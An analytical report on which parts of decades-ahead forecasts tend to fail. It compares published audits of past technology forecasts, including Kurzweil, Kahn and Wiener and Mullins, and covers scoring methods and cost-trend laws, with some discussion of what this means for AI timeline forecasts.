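# Which parts of decades-ahead forecasts fail, and what that implies for AI timelines

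## The parts of a long-range forecast and how each can be checked

A long-range forecast is a claim about the world made years or decades before the date it concerns. The field has no agreed definition, but ten years is a common minimum, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Long-range forecasting*. Engineers, government planners and professional futurists made many such forecasts in the twentieth century. Many of the target dates have now passed, and researchers have published audits that compare sets of past forecasts with what happened. The results are hard to interpret at a glance because one forecast usually combines several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. For example, a machine can appear in the predicted year but go unused, or a price can fall as forecast while the law changes in a way nobody expected. The questions for this report are which of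 these claims tend to fail and whether the same pattern applies to forecasts about artificial intelligence.

The answer matters because people already act on AI forecasts. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026), who leads a small forecasting nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating their own research by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo also asked for government intervention, including a large cut in the computing power that the leading companies use for AI research.

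People also base career decisions on forecasts. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, shifted its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) in 2025, and cited pooled predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus as one reason. Its cofounder Benjamin Todd builds career advice around three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades (Qureshi, 2026). In October 2025, 16% of the US students surveyed for Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers* said they had already changed their field of study because of AI's potential impact. Gallup drew them from an opt-in online panel, so the figure is rough. SurveyMonkey (2026) found in August that 39% of people in school had at least considered such a change.

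Nobody can yet score the forecasts behind these decisions in full. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored recent predictions by AI researchers, company heads and others against 18 months of progress, but a student choosing a degree needs to know about the 2030s and 2040s. A forecast's horizon is the time between making it and the date it is about. For horizons that long, the only complete record is of older forecasts about other things.

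### Five kinds of claim

A *trend claim* is that a measured quantity will reach a certain value by a certain time. A *capability claim* is that a technology able to do a certain thing will exist. A *timing claim* puts a date on an event. A *use claim* is about who will adopt a technology, what they will use it for, and how it will affect daily life, work or the economy. A *political claim* is about what governments and other institutions will do.

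Suppose someone in the 1960s wrote, "By 2000 businesses everywhere will use cheap computers." An auditor would have to check five separate claims in that sentence.

| Part | The claim inside the sentence | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | The price of a given amount of computing falls below some figure | A price series for a fixed amount of computing, corrected for inflation |
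| Capability | Someone builds a machine that can handle office work such as payroll | One working machine |
| Timing | The other claims come true by the end of 2000 | The year in which each of them did |
| Use | Firms in most countries, small ones included, run on these machines | Surveys of firms, by country and size |
| Political | No government keeps the machines from firms at home or abroad | Trade law and customs records |

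The sentence leaves most of this unspecified. It gives no price for "cheap" and no threshold for "everywhere", so two honest auditors could mark it differently. The forecaster assumed the political claim without stating it. Real audits have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that "Pervasive business use of computers" is one of the four best-rated items from Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 list of a hundred expected innovations. Its single averaged mark had to cover both the machines and their spread through offices.

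The parts of a forecast depend on one another. Falling prices make new machines feasible, and a machine has to exist before people can use it, but it can exist and go unused. *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), a look back at forecasts from the 1960s, gives the example of automated grocery and department stores, which were technically feasible but which people did not want. A forecaster who was right about a machine could also easily have been wrong about its effect on jobs, because effects can be the opposite of the obvious guess. In the interview with Qureshi, Todd gives the example of the cash machine, which halved the staff a bank branch needed. That made branches cheaper to open, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for 20 years.

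Timing claims depend more than any other part of a forecast on the other parts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain how their original model dated the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their model extended the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the forecast date was when the trend crossed a threshold. A METR time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. They call the weaknesses of this method huge. It is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upward. The date could therefore be years off even if the trend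 claim is exactly right.

A forecast date can also depend on a political claim. In the November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly an AI that would make a company's human researchers redundant, to 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Six weeks earlier, Kokotajlo, a member of that team, had asked the Senate for such a slowdown. If governments impose one and 2027 passes without the event, the forecast will be neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

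### Numerical is not the same as technical

A forecast can be numerical or verbal, and it can be about technology or about what people do. All four combinations occur. People often mix these two distinctions when they say that quantitative forecasts hold up better than forecasts about society. Three of the table's examples come from the old forecasts in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019); the laser is an illustration.

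| | Technical | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | A satellite system will relay data at gigabit rates by 2000 (made in 1975) | 52.0% of German women aged 15 to 64 will be registered as employed in 1990 (made in 1987) |
| Verbal | Lasers will cut metal | Large corporate farms with absentee owners will not be a significant share of farms by 2000 (made in 1983) |

Energy demand, which has its own long forecasting record, belongs in the same category as the German employment figure. It depends on population, what people buy, how they heat their homes and what governments tax, even though it is measured in exact units and appears in engineers' reports.

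A forecast that gives a number is easier to check, but the result can still be unclear. One forecast from 1967 put the US population aged 14 and over at about 232 million in 2000. The auditors whose work Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially, and one counted people from 15 up. Forecasts without numbers are usually harder to check. One forecast from 1964 was for a central data store "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Whether that came true, and in which decade, depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

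The hypothesis therefore has two forms, each with some evidence behind it. In its *trend form*, claims that a measured quantity will continue along a steady path come true more often than claims about single events. Kahn and Wiener themselves thought "gross, long-term trends" far easier to project than sequences of unique events. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, checked their list and found about 80% of the computing and communication items correct, compared with fewer than half of all items. Albright attributed this success to sustained trends that were already visible in 1967.

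*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions from those fifty years with the outcomes and found that predictions of technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of changes in the technology itself. One reason to expect such a gap, given in the lecture notes *Is specific technological progress predictable?*, is that different societies can put the same technology to different uses, and people need time to decide what they want from an invention. Part of the gap might also come from how the predictions were scored, since it is far easier to confirm that a machine exists than that it changed family life.

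We can't use computing to distinguish the trend form from the technical form, because its best-known trends are both numerical and technical. Energy demand is numerical but not technical, so forecasts of it should have done well if the trend form is right and badly if the technical form is right. A verbal claim such as the one about lasers is technical but not numerical, so the expected results are reversed.

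### How auditors keep score

The *hit rate* is the share of checked forecasts that the auditor judges correct. Most audits lead with it, but it is easy to misread. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done very badly if each forecast was made with 90% confidence, but perfectly well if each was made with 50%. Old forecasts seldom state a probability. Those that indicate confidence at all tend to use a word like "possibly" or "likely", which different readers take to mean very different odds.

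*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster calls events 80% likely, about 80% of them happen. Good forecasting requires calibration, but calibration alone doesn't show much skill, because anyone can be perfectly calibrated about coin flips by saying 50% every time.

The *Brier score* rewards calibration and also rewards saying something more informative than 50%. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, square it, and average over all $N$ forecasts:

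$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. For a forecaster who gives an event 80%:

- it happens: $(0.8 - 1)^2 = 0.04$
- it doesn't happen: $(0.8 - 0)^2 = 0.64$

With one of each, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. Overconfidence costs more than ignorance. The formula also gives forecasters no reason to shade their answers, since they get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. (Some authors count the error on both "happens" and "doesn't happen", which doubles every figure, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.)

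None of these measures accounts for how hard the questions are. A forecaster could fill a list with easy claims, such as that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. The remedy is to compare the forecasts with a *baseline*, a simple rival forecast on the same questions, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Skill is how much more accurate the forecaster is than the baseline. The political scientist Philip Tetlock used a cruder comparison in a well-known study of expert judgment. Every question had a fixed set of answers, so Tetlock could compare the experts with random guessing, which he likened to a dart-throwing chimp. Guessing would get a two-answer question right half the time and a three-answer question a third of the time. Muehlhauser found that old long-range forecasts rarely allow either comparison. Hardly anyone polled the public in 1967 on the same list of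 inventions, and "there will be reliable weather forecasts" has no fixed set of alternatives.

The last term, *false negative*, means something important that happened and that the forecaster did not predict. Hit rates don't include false negatives, because an auditor calculates them by checking only the predictions on a list. A futurist could therefore score 90% on a list that omits the most important invention of the period.

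Forecasts that spread probability over every possible value make such misses easier to see. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimates in autumn 2026 that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. METR's estimate is rough, but Lifland's team could measure how surprising it was because they had published the whole distribution.

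### Why a chain is weaker than its links

A bundled forecast comes true only if every part does. Take five claims, each with an 80% chance, and suppose that they are independent, so that the truth of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five hold is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33.$$

A forecaster can be fairly sure of each step in a forecast and still have good reason to bet two to one against all of them happening. Adding detail lowers the odds in the same way. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of superhuman AI, as concrete and quantitative as possible because claims about the future are so often vague. They accepted that it would therefore depict only one of many possible futures. The detail made the scenario checkable but also very unlikely to come true exactly as written.

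The claims in a real forecast are usually correlated, so the simple product is only a guide. The exact rule multiplies the chance of the first claim by the chance of the second *given that the first came true*, and so on. For example, business use of computers is much more likely if computers do become cheap. If the first claim has an 80% chance, and the later ones have chances of 90%, 90%, 95% and 95% once the earlier ones have come true, the chance that all five come true is 58%. If the five claims either all come true or all fail, that chance is 80%.

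Forgetting this can produce large errors. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy* describes how, in August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each at most a 50% chance, and arrived at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets stood at 75%. The initial 2% may have been defensible, but it was a mistake to keep the later stages at 50% even assuming Trump had passed the first four. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that the whole approach is "a doomed methodology", because anyone can push any probability toward zero by adding stages.

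That goes too far, at least when the forecaster honestly conditions each step on the earlier ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, ranging from 16% to 95%, and got 0.4% for AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They concede that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they tried to estimate each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and some of the correlations they considered lower the overall odds. They argue that war and heavy regulation are more likely in a world close to AGI.

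Listing the steps separately also lets a critic see which one affects the final probability most. Five of the ten steps concern avoiding delays from regulation, AI-prompted caution, war, pandemics and economic depression. Setting all five to 100% raises the final probability only from 0.4% to about 1.1%. Another step, given a 16% probability, is that the running cost of AGI falls below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. Setting that step alone to 100% raises the final probability to 2.5%.

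## Why published audits report such different hit rates

Albright judged fewer than half of Kahn and Wiener's expected innovations correct, while Kott and Perconti (2018) found a hit rate of about 76% for forecasts of military technology. Some of that gap reflects how good the forecasters were, but much of it comes from the auditors' choices, such as which sentences to count as forecasts and how late an event can happen and still count as a hit. The effect of these choices is easiest to see when many judges have scored the same forecaster.

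### One forecaster, scores from 7% to 94%

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who holds that information technologies improve exponentially and predictably. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 "entirely correct" and 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. "Essentially correct" meant that the predicted thing was still a few years away. Earlier in 2010, he had published a different tally of the book's predictions for 2009. The journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* that in this tally, 102 of 108 predictions, or 94%, were entirely or essentially correct.

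Peter Diamandis, who cofounded Singularity University with Kurzweil, repeated the 86% in an article and cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions. In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu scored that list, as it stood when the article came out, and found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7%. (A looser choice of what to include gave 7 of 62.) The 86% and the 7% are for different sets of predictions. Kurzweil's 147 were all about 2009, while the Wikipedia list also had dozens about 2019, so even a neutral judge would have got different percentages from the two lists.

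For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong asked nine volunteers to rate Kurzweil's statements about 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". They put 42% of their ratings on the true side and 46% on the false side. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia and given nearly the same instructions, put 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side.

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions about 2019, and the results were much worse. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports in his 2022 essay *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that 52% were outright "false", and that predictions on the false side outnumbered those on the true side by almost three to one.

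| Judge | Statements | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010, as reported in IEEE Spectrum | 108 about 2009 | True, or a few years away | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | True, or a few years away | 86% |
| Nine volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil* | 172 about 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" by 2011 | 42% of ratings |
| Youtopia volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil* | 171 about 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" by 2011 | 30% of ratings |
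| Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | "True" or "weakly true" in 2019 | about 24% of ratings |
| Luu, 2022 | 59, mostly about 2009 and 2019 | True as written and on time | 7% |

The judges mostly agreed about the facts. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would use computer displays that project images onto the eye. He marks this correct because some US Army units had such displays, Japanese firms were making them, and the prediction never said they would be common. Luu marks it wrong because pilots already wore head-mounted displays in 1999, so use by a few specialists can't make the forecast a success. They disagree about whether "are used" means used by anyone at all. Armstrong's instructions to the volunteers, set out in *Assessing Kurzweil*, are closer to Luu's reading. Volunteers were to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt and to consider whether someone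 who believed the prediction in 1999 could have profited from it.

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would come in many shapes and would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He counts this as correct because people carry phones in their pockets and wear iPods as pins. Rennie was willing to call a phone a computer, and even a sort of body ornament, but asked who was carrying the dozen networked computers described in the same passage. Luu assessed a shorter version from the Wikipedia list, in which people use computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books". Luu judged that only the book-sized ones were in use and scored the prediction as a miss because the list uses "and". A judge who gave partial credit would have scored it as a quarter right.

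Hit rates also depend on how the judge divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the volunteers said in the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil* that they had marked the first half false and the second half true. This split gives the sentence a score of 50%, although it is wrong as a single claim. The second half was also hardly a prediction, but the volunteers' instructions allowed no penalty for triviality and gave "Computers will get faster" as an example of a true prediction. Luu noticed that the few hits on the Wikipedia list were mostly trivial too, such as the prediction that no global economic collapse would happen by 2019.

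The same ratings can give different hit rates, depending on how they are combined. In the 2019 data, about 12% of the individual ratings were "true", or 24% with "weakly true" added. Luu averaged the ratings for each statement and rounded, which left 3 of 105 statements "true", or 3%. Luu calls the count of individual ratings meaningless because volunteers could skip statements. That objection is weak here, since 24 of the 34 volunteers rated everything, and removing the four who had left gaps didn't change the result to two significant figures. Averaging also distorts the result, because a statement stays at either end of the scale only if its raters nearly agree. For the same reason, averaging cuts the share of "false" from about half to 30%.

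None of these percentages is Kurzweil's real accuracy. The drop from 42% to about 24% between the two target years is more informative than either figure alone, because Armstrong used much the same scale both times. The 86% figure was far too high, since no outside group placed even half of the 2009 predictions on the true side of its scale. Armstrong still called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator" because he considered 30% much better than chance, but nobody in the discussion that followed could say how to calculate the hit rate expected by chance.

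Kurzweil isn't unusual in grading generously. In *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist reports that a review of the forecasts for 2025 he and his colleagues made in the 1990s rated 66% "correct" and 22% "essentially correct".

### One rule for hundreds of forecasts

Auditors can reduce their own discretion by fixing a rule in advance. Fye and colleagues (2013), working for a consultancy on a US defence department contract, did this for about 300 technology forecasts. If a forecast has a horizon of $h$ years, it succeeds when the event happens within 30% of $h$ on either side of the forecast date:

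$$|t_{\text{event}} - t_{\text{forecast}}| \le 0.3\,h$$

A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 counts as a success if the event happens between 1997 and 2003. If the event happens in 1995, the forecast counts as a failure, even though the forecaster was right that it would happen by 2000. About 38–39% of the forecasts with horizons up to ten years succeeded, but only 14% of the longer ones did.

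Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, then commissioned the same consultancy to study long-range forecasts in other fields. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) draws 769 forecasts with horizons of at least ten years from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies, several United Nations reports and Kahn and Wiener's book. The team looked for two independent sources on each outcome but accepted only one for 15% of the forecasts it checked. If a document gave a range of years, the team used that range instead of the 30% rule.

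The overall hit rate was 35% (152 of the 435 forecasts the team could check). The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

| | Successes | Checked | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By method** | | | |
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |
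| **By field** | | | |
| Demographics | 56 | 135 | 41% |
| Natural resources | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| Technology | 47 | 128 | 37% |
| Energy | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Environment | 7 | 24 | 29% |
| Economy | 17 | 91 | 19% |

In the first block, people who extrapolated numbers did three times as well as people who asked experts, which seems to support the trend form of the hypothesis. But so few documents used each method that nobody can separate the effect of the method from that of the particular people who used it. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. The quantitative trend forecasts came from three documents with very different hit rates: 68% for a NASA study, 43% for UN projections of urban and rural population, and 20% for a UN report on agriculture.

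The second block does not support the technical form. Technology forecasts did slightly worse than demographic ones, even though birth rates and migration are social. Economic forecasts did worst, even though much economic forecasting is numerical. The effects of field and method are hard to separate here too, because 53% of the economic forecasts came from scenario exercises and only 10% from quantitative trends.

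Mullins also found that the hit rate did not decline with horizon. It was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the rule allows an error of three years for a ten-year forecast and nine years for a 30-year forecast, so the hit rate would stay flat if errors grew in proportion to the horizon. The flat rate therefore does not show that 30-year forecasts are as accurate as ten-year ones.

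The choice of documents probably explains much of why Fye and colleagues got 14% for long-range technology forecasts when Mullins got 37%. The wider window doesn't explain the gap, because both used the same rule. In the two NASA studies in Mullins's sample, 34 of 65 forecasts succeeded. If all 65 count as technology forecasts, 13 of the remaining 63 technology forecasts succeeded, or 21%. Open Philanthropy chose the documents in Mullins's sample partly for analytical rigour, so the sample is not typical of old forecasts in general.

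Two of the study's headline findings are weaker than they sound. The first is that forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late. The team could calculate a timing error only for the 236 forecasts whose events had happened. This excludes the worst cases of optimism, such as things predicted for 1990 that still don't exist.

The other claim is that every method beats an uninformed guess. Mullins modelled a guess as a random date, which gave a success rate of 21%. Mullins then tested whether each method did significantly *worse* than that, found no evidence that any did, and concluded that all of them did better. But expert opinion had a success rate of only 17% after outliers were removed, which is lower than the rate for guessing. The trend, model and scenario forecasts do beat 21% by more than luck would explain, but the 21% depends on arbitrary choices about which years the random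 dates could fall in. Muehlhauser did not find this model of guessing convincing.

A fixed rule also can't help with forecasts that nobody manages to check. The team judged 761 forecasts specific enough to assess but resolved only 57% of them, because it lacked the time or good information to resolve the rest. The hit rate would be 20% if every unresolved forecast had failed and 63% if every one had succeeded.

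### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted a track record of predictions more like forecasts of advanced AI, made by people who had thought about future technology but were not famous for being right. He chose three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a small consultancy, spent about eight weeks extracting predictions from roughly a third of their non-fiction. Arb marked each prediction as correct or incorrect, or put it in a third group for ambiguous cases and near misses. Karnofsky left the third group out of the percentages, along with predictions that looked less than 30 years ahead.

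| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate as published | Hit rate if the third group counts as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky calls this record "fine". Asimov looks impressive because many of his hits were not obvious. In 1964, for example, he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents on their phone screens. Heinlein looks bad, and Clarke is somewhere in between. Karnofsky says he has no numerical standard for "fine" and invites readers to judge the predictions for themselves. Arb's scorers did rate each prediction's difficulty, but they did so in hindsight. Clarke's hit rate on the difficult predictions was 58%, higher than on his whole set, so the ratings may not have measured difficulty.

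Luu accuses Karnofsky of rounding up and argues that near misses should count as misses. The last column shows the most this could change each writer's hit rate, which is always less than ten points. A more serious complaint is that some of the "correct" items aren't predictions. One is a string of questions about whether computers would make sport less interesting. Another is the claim that computers' ability to foster creativity "may well" be used to the full, which no outcome could have refuted. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. We can therefore learn a lot about capability claims from the percentages, but almost nothing about timing claims. Luu accepts that the three writers would still do much better than professional futurists under a stricter reading.

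Luu's own scores for futurists are very low. Luu chose the futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones, which prevented picking only the failures. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% for the part of a 1997 book that Luu read. The business author Patrick Dixon got 10% for a 1998 book, the best result of anyone on the list with enough concrete predictions to score. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but wrong to conclude that homes would have a large number of them by 2005.

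For comparison, Luu also looked at people remembered for being right. Steve Yegge, a software engineer at Amazon and later Google, scored 4.5 out of 9 on his 2004 predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s contain few dated claims, but Luu rates their general picture of the internet's future as uncannily good. By Luu's account, Yegge and the Microsoft executives knew their subject in detail, had a lot of information from inside their companies, and were highly critical of their own mistakes. The futurists tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew superficially. Caplan mostly waited for other people to make rash claims, then bet against them.

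This account is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it. Luu chose the second group because they had been right, and most of Yegge's predictions looked only five to ten years ahead. Expertise and inside information are also not enough to make forecasts accurate. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had both and said there was "no chance" of the iPhone gaining significant market share.

### Which claims go missing

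Muehlhauser had hoped to learn from old forecasts how far to trust new ones, and ended up with seven reasons why this is hard.

1. The wording is often too vague to judge. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast of "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000 could mean one universal vaccine, a vaccine against several diseases, or wide delivery of many vaccines.
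2. Precise forecasts can lack reliable data. For a forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, Mullins's team found figures for other years but not for 2000.
3. Forecasters rarely say how confident they are.
4. There is usually no baseline to compare them with.
5. They had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent exercises ever went back to check them.
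6. The studies are not experiments, so they can't show why one group of forecasts did better than another.
7. Old forecasts may differ too much from the ones a reader cares about today.

The first two affect claims about how people will live more than claims about quantities like carbon dioxide, which has a unit and an official data series. Another of the 1964 forecasts was that automation would have advanced by 2000 "from many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". An auditor has to decide how many services count as "many" and whether a chess program has a high IQ, and can score the forecast as either a hit or a miss depending on those choices.

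Auditors often leave such claims out. Luu gave no percentage to John Naisbitt or Alvin Toffler, two of the best-known writers on social change, because their predictions were too vague. Luu still thought Naisbitt's general picture was better than those of most others on the list. Mullins included *Global Trends 2015*, a US intelligence report from 2000, but could validate only one forecast from it. The six fields in that study don't include politics or daily life. An overall hit rate of 35% therefore provides almost no evidence about political claims, and not much about use claims.

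The scores for vague claims that stay in an audit depend on how charitably the judge reads them. The immunisation forecast puzzled Mullins's researchers because vaccines against particular diseases had existed for decades before 1964. A forecast of a light rocket weapon for soldiers by 1984 puzzled them too, since the bazooka dates from 1942. They assumed that they were misreading the forecasters. A less charitable judge would have said that both forecasts described things that already existed, and a more generous one would have counted both as hits. Kurzweil's forecast of eye displays leaves the same room for interpretation. Differences in interpretation could explain part of the gap that Wise found between predictions of technologies and predictions of their effects.

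Arb's scores allow a partial check, because Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about its interaction with the economy or culture. The figures for the second group come from subtracting the first group from the totals Karnofsky gives. For the three writers together, 51% of the technical predictions were right (110 of 216), compared with 35% of the second group (61 of 173). Each writer did better on the technical predictions. Arb's scorers didn't find the second group harder to judge. They marked 13% of it ambiguous or a near miss, against 17% of the technical predictions. If all of those count as misses, the rates become 42% for the technical predictions and 31% for the second group. If they all count as hits, the rates become 59% and 44%.

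So Arb's handling of unclear cases doesn't explain the gap in this sample. The gap could still arise because the scorers read the social claims they felt able to judge more strictly than the technical ones, or because the writers were bolder about society than about machines. It is modest evidence for the technical form of the hypothesis, and it comes from three authors, one of whom made most of the predictions.

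### What makes two hit rates comparable

An auditor who wants others to be able to use a hit rate has to publish every statement in its original wording, and say who chose the statements and how compound sentences were split. Kurzweil counted both 108 and 147 predictions in the same book, which shows how the total can depend on these choices. The auditor also has to report how many forecasts of each kind were left out at each stage, so that readers can work out bounds like the 20% and 63% above.

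Auditors should also publish their scoring rule, including how it treats early and late arrival, near misses, and words like "common". Since the allowed error may grow with the horizon, they should also report errors in years, and include predicted events that have not happened yet. At least two people should score each statement independently, preferably without knowing who made it, and report how often they disagreed.

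Even then, nobody can rank two forecasters without a baseline for each one's statements, because one of them may have answered easier questions. When a forecast is a number with a long data series behind it, anyone can still calculate the baseline today.

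## Trends in the cost and performance of technologies

Technology prices are useful for testing forecasts because many have long records in a fairly steady unit. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares that fall with the price of coal, which after inflation has moved within a factor of about three for 150 years without any long-term trend, and with US nuclear electricity, which became two or three times more expensive. The paper then imagines a sceptic asking why the next 20 years couldn't bring the reverse, with cheap coal and expensive solar. Nobody can rule that out, but researchers can measure how well such trends have held up.

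### How to extrapolate a trend

1. Correct each year's price for inflation and take its logarithm. A price that falls by the same percentage every year then forms a straight line.
2. Calculate the average yearly change. For solar modules since 1980 it was −0.10 in natural logarithms, a fall of just under 10% a year.
3. Continue the line at that rate from the latest price to the target year.
4. Draw an error band around the line. The band should widen with the horizon, and it should be wider if past prices jumped around a lot or if the record is short.

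Many older studies instead fitted a regression line to all the data points and forecast from the line. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) did this for the cost of solar electricity, using data up to 2009. Costs had recently risen above the long-run line, so the forecast begins with a sharp one-year drop back towards it. Industry experts expected the rise to be short-lived, but the method would have produced the drop regardless. Farmer and Lafond found that starting from the latest price gives more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons.

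*Moore's law* in its general form is steady exponential change with time. Gordon Moore, a former head of Intel, made the original and narrower prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. For a cost that starts at $p_0$ and falls at a yearly rate $g$, the general form is

$$p_t = p_0\,e^{-gt}.$$

*Wright's law* takes its name from Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes in 1936. Under this law, cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. If $x$ is the total number of units ever made, then

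$$p = B\,x^{-w},$$

and each doubling multiplies the cost by $2^{-w}$. With $w = 0.32$, for example, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%.

The laws have different implications for policy. Under Moore's law, someone who wants cheaper solar panels only has to wait. Under Wright's law, costs fall as more panels are made, so a government could speed up the fall by subsidising them. This would only work if production causes the fall in cost. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that causation can also run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

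### Testing the laws on past data

Nagy's team collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and beer. The records ran for 10 to 39 years. The team then used *hindcasting*, which means they fitted six formulas to the data up to a past year, forecast every later year in the record, and repeated this from each subsequent starting year.

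Hindcasting is a harder test than checking how well a curve fits past data. One of the six formulas, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors on later years, so the team dropped it. The team then analysed 37,745 forecast errors from the other five formulas, which included each law on its own.

These five formulas performed similarly. A typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 at ten years and about 3 at twenty. (The team measured the error in powers of ten and modelled its square root, which started at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by 0.024 to 0.028 a year.) Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

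Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Devendra Sahal proposed an explanation for their similarity in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, it doubles at regular intervals, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling (Wright's law) is also a fixed percentage fall per year (Moore's law). Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every series. Lafond and colleagues, using a different statistical model on 51 products, also found that the two laws forecast about equally well.

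The data therefore can't show which law is right. Telling them apart would take many cases in which production growth sped up, stopped or reversed. Solar production was doubling roughly every three years when Nagy and colleagues wrote. If that growth had accelerated, costs should have fallen faster under Wright's law but not under Moore's.

The tests also make Wright's law look more accurate than it would be in real forecasting, because Lafond's team gave each hindcast the true production figures for later years. A real forecaster must predict production first, which adds another source of error.

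### The width of the error band

Farmer and Lafond tested Moore's law alone, on 53 technologies. They used only six years of prices for each forecast, so that short records could still yield many tests, and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by an average amount plus a random shock, and nothing later cancels the shock. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the shocks, $t$ the horizon in years and $m$ the number of yearly changes in the record, then

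$$\text{variance of the error} = s^2\left(t + \frac{t^2}{m}\right).$$

The $t$ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The $t^2/m$ comes from the forecaster's error in estimating the average rate, which adds to the forecast error every year. The two terms are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. When a forecaster looks 30 years ahead from ten years of data, most of the uncertainty comes from the estimated rate.

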